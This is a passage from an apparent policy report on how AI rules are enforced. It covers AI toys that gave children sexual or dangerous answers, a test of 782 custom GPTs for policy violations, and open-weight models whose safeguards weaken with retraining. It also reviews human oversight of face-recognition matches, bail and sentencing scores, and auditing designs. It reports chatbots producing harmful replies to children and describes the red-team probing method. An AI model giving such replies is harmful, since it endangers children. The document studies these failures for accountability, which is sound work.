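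OpenAI blamed FoloToy for violating its policies. That was fair, since FoloToy had put the model in a toy for small children, but OpenAI's model had written the replies. FoloToy's response only partly fits the prediction that each party will blame the next. It withdrew its whole range without a court order, though by then it had lost access to the model and was facing news coverage around the world.

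FoloToy suffered little more than a short interruption from the suspension, because another supplier's chatbot could do the same job. Changing models can take little engineering work, unlike replacing a hospital's record system. A suspension would do more harm if a product depended on something only one supplier offered. It should also worry a well-known company with a reputation to protect more, such as Mattel, which makes Barbie and has a partnership with OpenAI. A small toymaker may simply move from a strict supplier to a less strict one.

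### Toys tested since

Later tests found similar problems in AI toys other than Kumma. In its *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026), Common Sense Media judged 27% of the outputs it got from AI toys unsuitable for children, although all the toys had safeguards for sensitive topics.

In November PIRG published tests of seven more chatbot toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives. The safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on, so a toymaker that tested only a few questions before launch could miss the problem.

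PIRG criticised Alilo's toy bunny in December 2025. Alilo advertised it as using GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI was then investigating whether Alilo used its API at all. A supplier can't suspend a developer it can't identify. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reports an extreme case in which nobody could find out who made an AI plush toy for three-year-olds. When the BBC tested the toy, it answered a question about sex with advice for someone at risk of self-harm.

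Shops can punish a toymaker whichever model it uses, so it can't escape this by switching from OpenAI to ByteDance. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged. In early December Amazon also removed AI toys from at least eight brands. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, much as OpenAI once did with apps. A toymaker might get around Amazon's restrictions by relabelling its toy for adults, because AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. It could also sell on another site, such as eBay, which had not followed Amazon's example when *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) described the removals.

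Legislators have started to act too. In September 2026 California's governor signed several bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The trade blog toynews-online.biz reports in *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) that from January 1 the state will also pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16. If that is right, an inspector would need to show only that a product was an AI chatbot toy for that age group, not that it had said anything harmful.

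Federal privacy law already covers the data a toy collects, but not its advice about matches. In March, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter in which US senators cited PIRG's finding that some toys collected children's data without proper consent.

### A test of 782 chatbots

PIRG's tests covered a few toys. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest measurement of compliance, based on tests of custom GPTs. These are chatbots that users create by giving OpenAI's model written instructions, and sometimes documents or links to other services. OpenAI reviews them before they appear in its GPT Store. Their creators are often individuals rather than companies, but like toymakers, they use a supplier's model and are subject to its rules.

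The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and tested 782 of the chatbots they found. A program sent each one five direct requests that invited it to break a rule. GPT-4o then judged the replies against the researchers' more detailed version of OpenAI's policy. On a sample of 40 replies, its judgments almost always matched a human's.

Of the 782 chatbots, 459 (58.7%) broke the policy at least once:

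| Type of chatbot | Rule tested | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic | No chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% |
| Academic | No academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | No compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% |

The 58.7% figure describes the chatbots tested, not the whole store, because the search terms picked out chatbots that were likely to break the rules, especially in the romantic group. A chatbot also failed if just one of its five replies broke the policy. If each reply had an independent 16% chance of doing so, about 58% of chatbots would fail. On the other hand, the test used only single, direct questions, so it would have missed chatbots whose safeguards weaken over a long conversation.

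The number of violations also depends on how the policy is read. The researchers counted a complete essay written by a chatbot on request as a violation. Whether that is dishonest depends on whether a student hands the essay in, information unavailable to both the model and the researchers.

Most of the violations seem to have come from the model, not from the people who customised it. Rodriguez and colleagues put 688 of the question sets to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4, and 93% got the same verdict as with the custom versions. By their counts, the custom versions failed on 382 sets (56%) and the plain model on 362 (53%). An app developer who adds little to a model may therefore inherit behaviour that the supplier's policy forbids. The romantic chatbots are a partial exception, because some creators had deliberately given them the role of a partner or added links to outside services.

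The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI replied that they should report each chatbot through a public form, which they considered impractical. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots they had reported were gone.

Lack of money does little to explain the rest. The whole evaluation cost $10.06 in computing, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot. Having a person spend five minutes on each would cost roughly $1.25 per chatbot. OpenAI would still need people to check the verdicts and hear appeals, but it could afford to run such a test often.

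### What the published figures leave out

Suppliers publish some enforcement data, but it shows little about app developers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts from July to December 2025. The company can ban accounts for breaking its consumer terms, commercial terms or rules on supported countries, as well as its usage policy, so the total could include very few app developers or a great many.

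Even a separate count of banned developers would be hard to interpret, because a supplier that banned 500 in a year might have caught nearly all the offenders or only a small fraction. Testing a random sample of apps, as Rodriguez and colleagues tested custom GPTs, would give a much better idea of how many break the rules. Without such a sample, outsiders can't tell whether developers comply, which is the same problem of "null compliance" seen with New York's hiring law.

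### Models that anyone can download

Enforcement is harder still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Some have licences that ban certain uses. Meta, for example, has attached an acceptable use policy to its Llama models. Others have a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which has no list of banned uses, so developers may have no usage policy to follow.

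Where a ban exists, the supplier has few ways to enforce it. The conversations never pass through its computers, so it can't monitor them or cut off the developer's access. It would have to find out that a product used its model, identify the developer, and probably sue, perhaps in another country, so a toymaker that nobody can trace faces little risk.

The developer can also retrain the model. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research in which further training weakened a model's safeguards even when the new data were harmless. A toymaker that trains a model to talk like a bear might therefore make it less safe.

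A careful developer does benefit from open weights, because it can keep children's conversations on its own computers and no supplier can change the model without warning.

### How much suppliers can control

Suppliers argue that developers know their products and users best. Anthropic's guidelines describe organisations that serve minors as "best situated" to understand how people use their products, and OpenAI has told PIRG that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. This argument is strong for the recruiter with 400 résumés, because no supplier can see whether someone opened a file, but weaker for a toy that its maker openly sells to children.

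In March 2026, PIRG tested how much model suppliers ask developers by applying for access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

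NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that one of the three was Anthropic's. Asking the question therefore didn't prevent the chatbot from being made. This may not be a failure, because Anthropic allows products for minors and PIRG never sold the bear. But the answer is useful only if the supplier acts on it, for example by testing the product or watching its traffic more closely. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone building products for children.

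Suppliers could also check which products on sale are said to use their models. NBC News counted more than two dozen toys whose makers claimed to use leading companies' models. Google bans its models from products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online marketed as running on its Gemini models. Some of these claims may be false, but Google could search for "Gemini" as easily as PIRG did, then check whether the toymaker had an account.

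Reviewing every app before launch would be slow and would burden many harmless products. But OpenAI already reviews apps from a few kinds of customer, including police forces and companies that resell access to its models, and it could add products for young children to that list. Some developers would lie, but a false answer would give the supplier a clear reason to close the account. A drawback of closer monitoring is that the supplier would examine more of what children tell their toys.

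Suppliers also offer developers ready-made protections. In March 2026 OpenAI released safety rules for teenagers that developers can build into their products, but called them only a starting point, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). Developers must choose to use these rules, so they will probably help careful toymakers more than careless ones unless OpenAI turns them on by default. Anthropic says it may provide standing instructions on child safety.

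## Police and judges: rules that a person must make the final decision

Many AI rules rely on a person to make the final decision as the last safeguard. The requirements for reviewers in Colorado's act and overseers in the EU AI Act don't take effect until 2027, so nobody knows how well those people will do. Police officers and judges have worked under similar rules for years. Some officers have relied on software when their own policies forbade it, and judges in Kentucky often rejected a recommendation that the law told them to consider.

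### Why a face match is only a lead

Police use face recognition to identify a person in a photograph, often a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with a database, typically of mugshots, and returns the pictures that look most similar. An officer or a trained examiner then picks one or none.

Many departments treat the result only as a lead. Officers may investigate the person, but they need independent evidence before arresting them. The St. Louis policy, for example, warns that results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

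One reason for the rule is that the software returns the closest faces it has, even if the culprit's photo isn't in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches, and the culprit's photo is in the database for 60 of them. The examiner picks the culprit in 54 of these and nobody in the other six. In the remaining 40 searches, the examiner rejects every candidate 30 times and picks a lookalike ten times. Police now have 64 leads, and ten of them (16%) point to an innocent person.

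Officers often show a witness a photo lineup next. If the witness picks the suspect, that is not the independent evidence it appears to be, because the software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, said in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

Suppose that in the example, witnesses pick the real culprit 80% of the time and a lookalike 60% of the time. They would confirm about 43 correct leads and six wrong ones, so about 12% of the confirmed suspects would be innocent. If the ten innocent suspects had looked no more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, witnesses might have picked them only 10% of the time, and the share would be about 2%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why a match and a lineup together can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

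### Arrests on a match alone

The newspaper's reporters identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of these shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

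The figure of 15 out of 23 refers to departments rather than arrests, so a department that broke the rule once counts the same as one that broke it every week. The 23 also kept detailed records and released them, which careless departments may be less likely to do. Outsiders can't tell whether the 17 departments with vague records followed the rule, much as with New York's hiring law.

The investigation counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match. Police failed to check alibis in six of the cases and to collect key evidence in five (Fortune, 2025). By spring 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of at least 14 wrongful arrests, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. A list from the ACLU of Georgia includes several from 2025, so the problem continued after the newspaper's report. The true number is probably higher. According to the trade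 news site Biometric Update's account of an earlier investigation by the same newspaper, the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software.

Seven of the first eight were Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. That may be part of the reason, but the number also depends on whose faces police search for and how carefully they follow up. Eight cases are too few to separate these causes.

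One of the eight was Christopher Gatlin. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Detective Matthew Shute studied the video, visited homeless shelters and repeatedly called the guard, who remembered almost nothing because of a brain injury. Months later, Shute used software to search for a match to a blurry still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, but the search returned several names, including Gatlin's.

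Officers then showed the guard six photos. He first pointed to another man. An officer encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. When the guard switched to Gatlin, the officer replied "Okay!" and had him sign the photo. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

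Lipsky's argument about overloaded workers explains little here, because Shute had already spent months on the case. It seems more likely that the investigation had stalled and the software supplied a name.

Better software would not remove the need for the rule on independent evidence, because a correct match can still lead to a wrongful arrest. Police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after face recognition correctly identified him in a bank's video. He had been at the bank that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

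Louis Kelly, a prosecutor in Kentucky, defended arrests in the town of Florence that were made without corroboration, arguing that officers must be free to use common sense in identifying suspects. His argument is reasonable if an officer already knows the person in a clear video, but weaker if the officer is comparing two strangers' faces, which people do badly.

### How well people check a match

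Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In a 2012 experiment that The Washington Post describes, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a computer had placed the print at the top of its list.

Checking faces is hard even without this bias. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to look for a target's face in lists of candidates from a passport system. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Daily practice therefore seems to help much less than specialist training and selection, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of training from those of selection.

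Even a trained examiner can be wrong. Jennifer Coulson, who examined images for the state of Michigan, chose Robert Williams from hundreds of possible matches for a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop. She later testified that she "loved" details such as his facial hair and the thickness of his lips. Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent.

GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) that all seven Justice and Homeland Security agencies it reviewed had started using face recognition services without requiring staff to take training in face recognition. The six agencies with usable data ran about 60,000 searches before they had such a requirement. GAO later testified that by April 2023 two of the seven agencies had introduced a requirement, three had stopped using the services, and two were still using them without requiring training.

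Some staff may have trained voluntarily, and the count of searches doesn't show how many led to mistakes. But these are large federal agencies, so a lack of money doesn't convincingly explain the delay. They accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations.

### Detroit's stricter rule

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules for its police. Those rules are enforceable for four years under the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. During that time the police may not propose weakening the new protections.

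Detroit already had a rule that a match was only a lead. The city's Board of Police Commissioners adopted it in 2019, but in February 2023 police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. The old rule barred arrests made solely on a match, so officers could seem to comply by adding a lineup. In Williams's case, they had shown photos to a shop employee who had not been present at the theft. The new rules specify what officers must do at each step:

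| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Search | Reasonable suspicion that it will help to solve a violent crime or a serious home invasion; still images only |
| Lead | Approval from two examiners and a supervisor; a report on flaws in the image and any edits to it |
| Lineup | Independent evidence against the suspect first; a witness who saw the culprit in person; an officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect |
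| Arrest | Reliable evidence beyond the match and the lineup; written approval from two commanders |
| Reporting | The lead report goes to prosecutors if they file charges; weekly figures go to the Board of Police Commissioners |

Any violation counts as major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal.

The police ran nine searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and about 100 in 2023, BridgeDetroit reports. The department credits the new policy, which is plausible because a match now requires more paperwork and no longer justifies even a lineup. But searches might have fallen anyway after three lawsuits and years of criticism, and there is no comparison city to show how much the settlement contributed.

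Examiners also seem to produce fewer leads per search. In 2020, about 60% of 115 requests led to a possible match. In 2025, one of the nine searches did. If the true rate were still 60%, the chance of getting at most one lead from nine searches would be less than 1%. Examiners may have become stricter, or officers may now use the software only as a last resort, with worse images.

Fewer searches should reduce the chance of a wrongful arrest, but they don't show that officers follow the arrest rule. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction, although with one lead in a year, it could find out by checking one file.

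The settlement also required an audit of cases from 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a match. If auditors found no independent evidence, the police had to notify prosecutors. The department confirmed that it had finished the audit but did not immediately provide a summary.

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the first days of January lists no searches that violated the policy. The department made this count itself, and the count doesn't cover what detectives did with the results. The requirement to give prosecutors the lead report may be a better check, because defence lawyers can challenge an arrest only if they learn how police found the suspect.

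### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must pay to go home before trial. The state has long scored defendants on the risk that they will miss court or commit another crime. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version of the score used from March 2011 to July 2013, which gave points for the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions.

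For example, someone who had lived locally for less than a year (2 points), had a misdemeanour conviction (2) and had a history of drug use (2) would score 6. If they were also facing an earlier charge (7), they would score 13, the top of the "moderate" risk range. If they also had no verified means of support (1), they would score 14 and be classed as "high" risk. The judge heard the category but not the score.

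In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up about 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail. Judges could still reject the recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the risk scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

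In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) measured the law's effect by comparing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to pay rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. The recommendation covered about 900 of every 1,000 defendants. Judges asked for no money from about 290 of those 900 before the law and from roughly 380 to 420 afterwards, so they still rejected the recommendation more than half the time.

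The law had a smaller effect on who went home before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) compared trends in more than a million Kentucky criminal cases before and after the law and found only a small increase in releases. Dropping the bail payment doesn't always free anyone, because some defendants could have paid it. The changes also faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes committed before trial both increased.

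The judges' resistance is therefore hard to call a simple failure. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail and got slightly fewer, with some loss of public safety. Whether judges should have released more people depends partly on how many missed court dates are acceptable in exchange for one person's freedom before trial, which can't be determined from a risk score.

### A racial gap between counties

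Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had about the same chance of avoiding money bail. Albright estimated that the recommendation raised this chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants.

The scores account for some of the resulting gap across all defendants, because Black defendants scored higher on average. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges' discretion.

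This does not necessarily mean that judges treated the Black and white defendants in front of them differently. Suppose that judges in two counties used to let 30% of defendants go without money bail. After the reform, the judge in the mostly white county raises this to 50% for everyone, and the judge in the other county raises it to 35%:

| | White defendants without money bail | Black defendants without money bail |
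|---|---|---|
| County A (50%) | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 |
| County B (35%) | 105 of 300 | 70 of 200 |
| Both counties | 555 of 1,200 (46%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but a six-point gap appears because more Black defendants live where the judge changed less. Most of the difference in Kentucky seems to have arisen this way. When Albright accounted for differences between judges, the difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. This is compatible with Stevenson's finding of no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

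Training each judge to treat defendants alike would therefore have done little to narrow the gap. The state would have had to find out why judges in some counties followed the recommendation less often.

### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Supporters of such tools hoped to standardise decisions and reserve jail and prison for the people most likely to reoffend (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The study detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

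Age was a large part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally been lenient towards young defendants because they consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite a high score may understand the risk and still think that youth should count in the defendant's favour.

The tool predicted reoffending, but judges also wanted to give people the punishment they deserved. The legislature could have told judges to ignore a defendant's youth or removed age from the score, but it left each judge to resolve the conflict, as Matland's work would suggest.

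Some of the departures are harder to defend. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Virginia judges using the tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. The discretion that lets a judge show mercy to a teenager also allows this disparity.

### When the person is right and the score is wrong

A person may also reject a score because they know something that it leaves out. The best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, they see a computer-generated score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong without the staff knowing.

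De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. They found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A fully automatic system would have acted on every faulty score.

Staff could do this because they had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records. A score that made a family with a long history of reports look safe would have seemed odd. Staff still missed some errors. This kind of fault is also probably easier to notice than a bias that affects all the scores for one group. If a tool has always rated poor families as riskier, a high score for another poor family looks normal.

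The researchers in the hotline study had the unusual advantage of knowing which scores were wrong. In bail cases, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Counting crimes among released defendants can also mislead, because a judge who jails almost everyone will see few new crimes. A fair test compares the judge with the tool at the same release rate. If each releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, the better one is whichever has fewer missed court dates and new crimes among its 700. Researchers must estimate some outcomes, because the judge will have jailed some of the people the tool would have released.

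### Does human review protect people or the tool?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that give people a role in checking governments' algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because officials can promise that a person will catch the mistakes.

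An earlier experiment supports the first objection. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. The scores also influenced their predictions in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. The hotline workers' success doesn't contradict this result, because these participants were not judges and had only brief written descriptions, while the workers had information that the tool lacked.

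The second objection applies to a case that Albright recounts. Researchers had found that a widely used healthcare algorithm was less likely to refer Black patients for extra care than equally sick white patients. The company behind it replied that the recommendation was only one of many pieces of information that doctors used. The Kentucky results weaken that defence, because a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the judges had plenty of other information.

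St. Louis also illustrates Green's concern. The city's policy acknowledged that the software was unreliable as evidence and relied on detectives to make up for it. The policy seemed sensible, but it did not stop Shute from searching with a poor image.

Critics of human review still have to say what should replace it. Letting the tool decide would have left the faulty hotline scores uncorrected. If agencies drop the tool, people will decide without it, and police made bad identifications long before face recognition. Mistaken witnesses played a part in 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. Green would require agencies, before using a tool, to show evidence that it is suitable and that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval.

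When a person makes the final decision, that person can also be questioned afterwards. Gatlin's lawyer, Brooke Lima, asked Shute in court whether he considered his method a reliable way to identify someone, and he answered, "I do not." The rule gave Lima a standard to hold him to, but it had not prevented the arrest, and Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail by the time she questioned him.

### Who takes the blame

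The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. That person protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors more than the design that had left them unprepared.

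In the face recognition cases, blame moved towards the officers. Michigan's state police declined to comment on Coulson's mistake but said that they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* similarly concluded from the newspaper's findings that police, not the software, make the arrests.

That is largely fair, because the officers in Gatlin's case, unlike the people Elish was describing, had more than a little control. They chose the image, ran the lineup and decided to make the arrest. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else. Local governments also bore some of the consequences. Woodbridge and Detroit each paid $300,000 to the man their police had arrested.

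Elish's idea applies better to a reviewer who has too little time or information to catch mistakes, such as a benefits caseworker with five minutes to review each refusal the software recommends. If the caseworker signs off on a wrong refusal, the office can blame the caseworker, even though managers chose the software and set the workload.

In Kentucky, blame seems to have moved the other way. People can see when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but they can't tell whether someone kept in jail would have behaved well. This gives Kentucky's elected judges a reason to be harsh. After the 2011 law, a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature.

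Albright thinks this is why the recommendation worked. Judges could already see the risk categories, so the law gave most of them little new information. In a 2025 version of the study, Albright accounted for judges who had previously ignored the categories and still found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Any judge could already see that people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them also rose by about 15 percentage points.

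The results are consistent with judges following the recommendation to avoid blame, but they don't prove that this was the reason. Judges may also have followed it because they respected the legislature, or because it had become the default. If Albright is right, though, reviewers have a reason to agree with the tool even when they have doubts, because they share the blame for a mistake if they agree but answer for the result alone if they overrule it.

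## Design choices that narrow the gap, and how well each has been tested

Human review often fails because the reviewer lacks the time, the information or a good reason to disagree with the tool. Lawmakers and suppliers have other options. Researchers have tested a few of them well, but mostly in factories and operating theatres, so the results apply to AI rules only if the settings are similar in the ways that matter.

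| Design choice | Field of the best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting without waiting for complaints | Workplace safety | Randomly chosen inspections, matched comparison firms |
| Assigning and paying auditors independently | Pollution | Randomised experiment |
| Required checklists | Surgery | Before-and-after studies that disagree |
| Public registers | Government AI tools | Counts of entries, state audits |
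| Safeguards switched on upstream | Chatbots | Indirect, from one large test |
| Shared testing and funding | Hospital AI | A survey |
| Appeal routes | AI and city services | Mostly examples of failure |

### Inspectors who don't wait for a complaint

An agency that relies on complaints hears only about breaches that somebody noticed. It can instead choose whom to inspect, preferably at random, so that every organisation has some chance of a visit.

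It is hard to tell whether inspections work, because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. This makes inspections look useless, since inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, but it also makes them look effective, since injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Levine's testimony to Congress (2012) reports that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, that the improvement lasted at least five years, and that the researchers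 found no loss of jobs, pay or sales. Of the inspected firms, 4.4% had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance.

The researchers counted insurance claims rather than the injuries in firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so inspections can appear to cause injuries in a study based on those logs. Judging AI inspections by the number of problems deployers report would introduce the same bias.

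A review by the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence "moderate". The inspecting agency chose firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to find comparison firms themselves. The study also didn't compare random inspections with those that follow a complaint, so it can't show which kind prevents more injuries per visit. The main argument for random inspections of AI tools is that so few people know enough to complain.

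The result carries over only if inspectors can recognise a breach. They can see that a machine has no guard, but they can't tell how far a recruiter relied on a score unless the employer keeps records. New York City's agency missed most of what the state's auditors found at the same 32 companies, so more visits of the same quality would achieve little. Correcting the breach must also reduce the harm. Fitting a guard protects the next worker, but posting a bias audit doesn't change the hiring tool.

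Random inspections could also measure how many organisations comply with AI rules, which counts of complaints or published audits cannot do. If an agency inspected 200 randomly chosen employers and found 60 in breach, the true rate among all employers would probably be between 24% and 36%.

### Auditors whom the audited firm doesn't choose

New York employers choose and pay the auditors who check their hiring tools, as is common in many industries. This gives auditors a reason to avoid reporting bad results, since the client can hire someone else next year.

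*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors were already barred from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

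The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For two years, about half of them had a new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
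- engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings, unannounced;
- in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The share of readings that falsely showed a plant was within the limit fell from about 29 in 100 under the old system to about five in 100 under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

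Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody knows how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and an auditor assigned at random could still skip the measurements if nobody rechecked them. A city that copied only the random assignment, which is the cheapest part, might not get the same result.

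The plants had good reason to care what the auditors reported, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. New York's hiring law sets no penalty for a bad result, so even honest audits might not change the tools, although rejected applicants could use the figures in court. Hiring audits may also be harder to recheck. Engineers can measure the same chimney twice, but if the records don't include applicants' race, a second auditor will get the same unreliable ratio as the first.

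The new system also did not lead more plants to file an audit. In the first year, 70% of the plants under the new system filed one, compared with 74% of the others, and in the second year the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some plants didn't file even though the regulator could close them for it, usually claiming that the rule did not cover them. Independent auditors can therefore improve the audits that are filed, but preventing organizations from deciding for themselves that a rule doesn't cover them requires a separate remedy, such as Colorado's presumption that a tool influenced the decision.

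### Why surgical checklists disappointed in Ontario

A checklist turns a general duty to be careful into specific steps. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the operation and where on the body it will be done.

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths and complications fell sharply at hospitals that adopted a surgical safety checklist, and thousands of hospitals then adopted it. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required the province's hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three-month periods before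 and after adoption.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Haynes and colleagues | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives there. But a fall of nearly half, as in the first study, is very unlikely.

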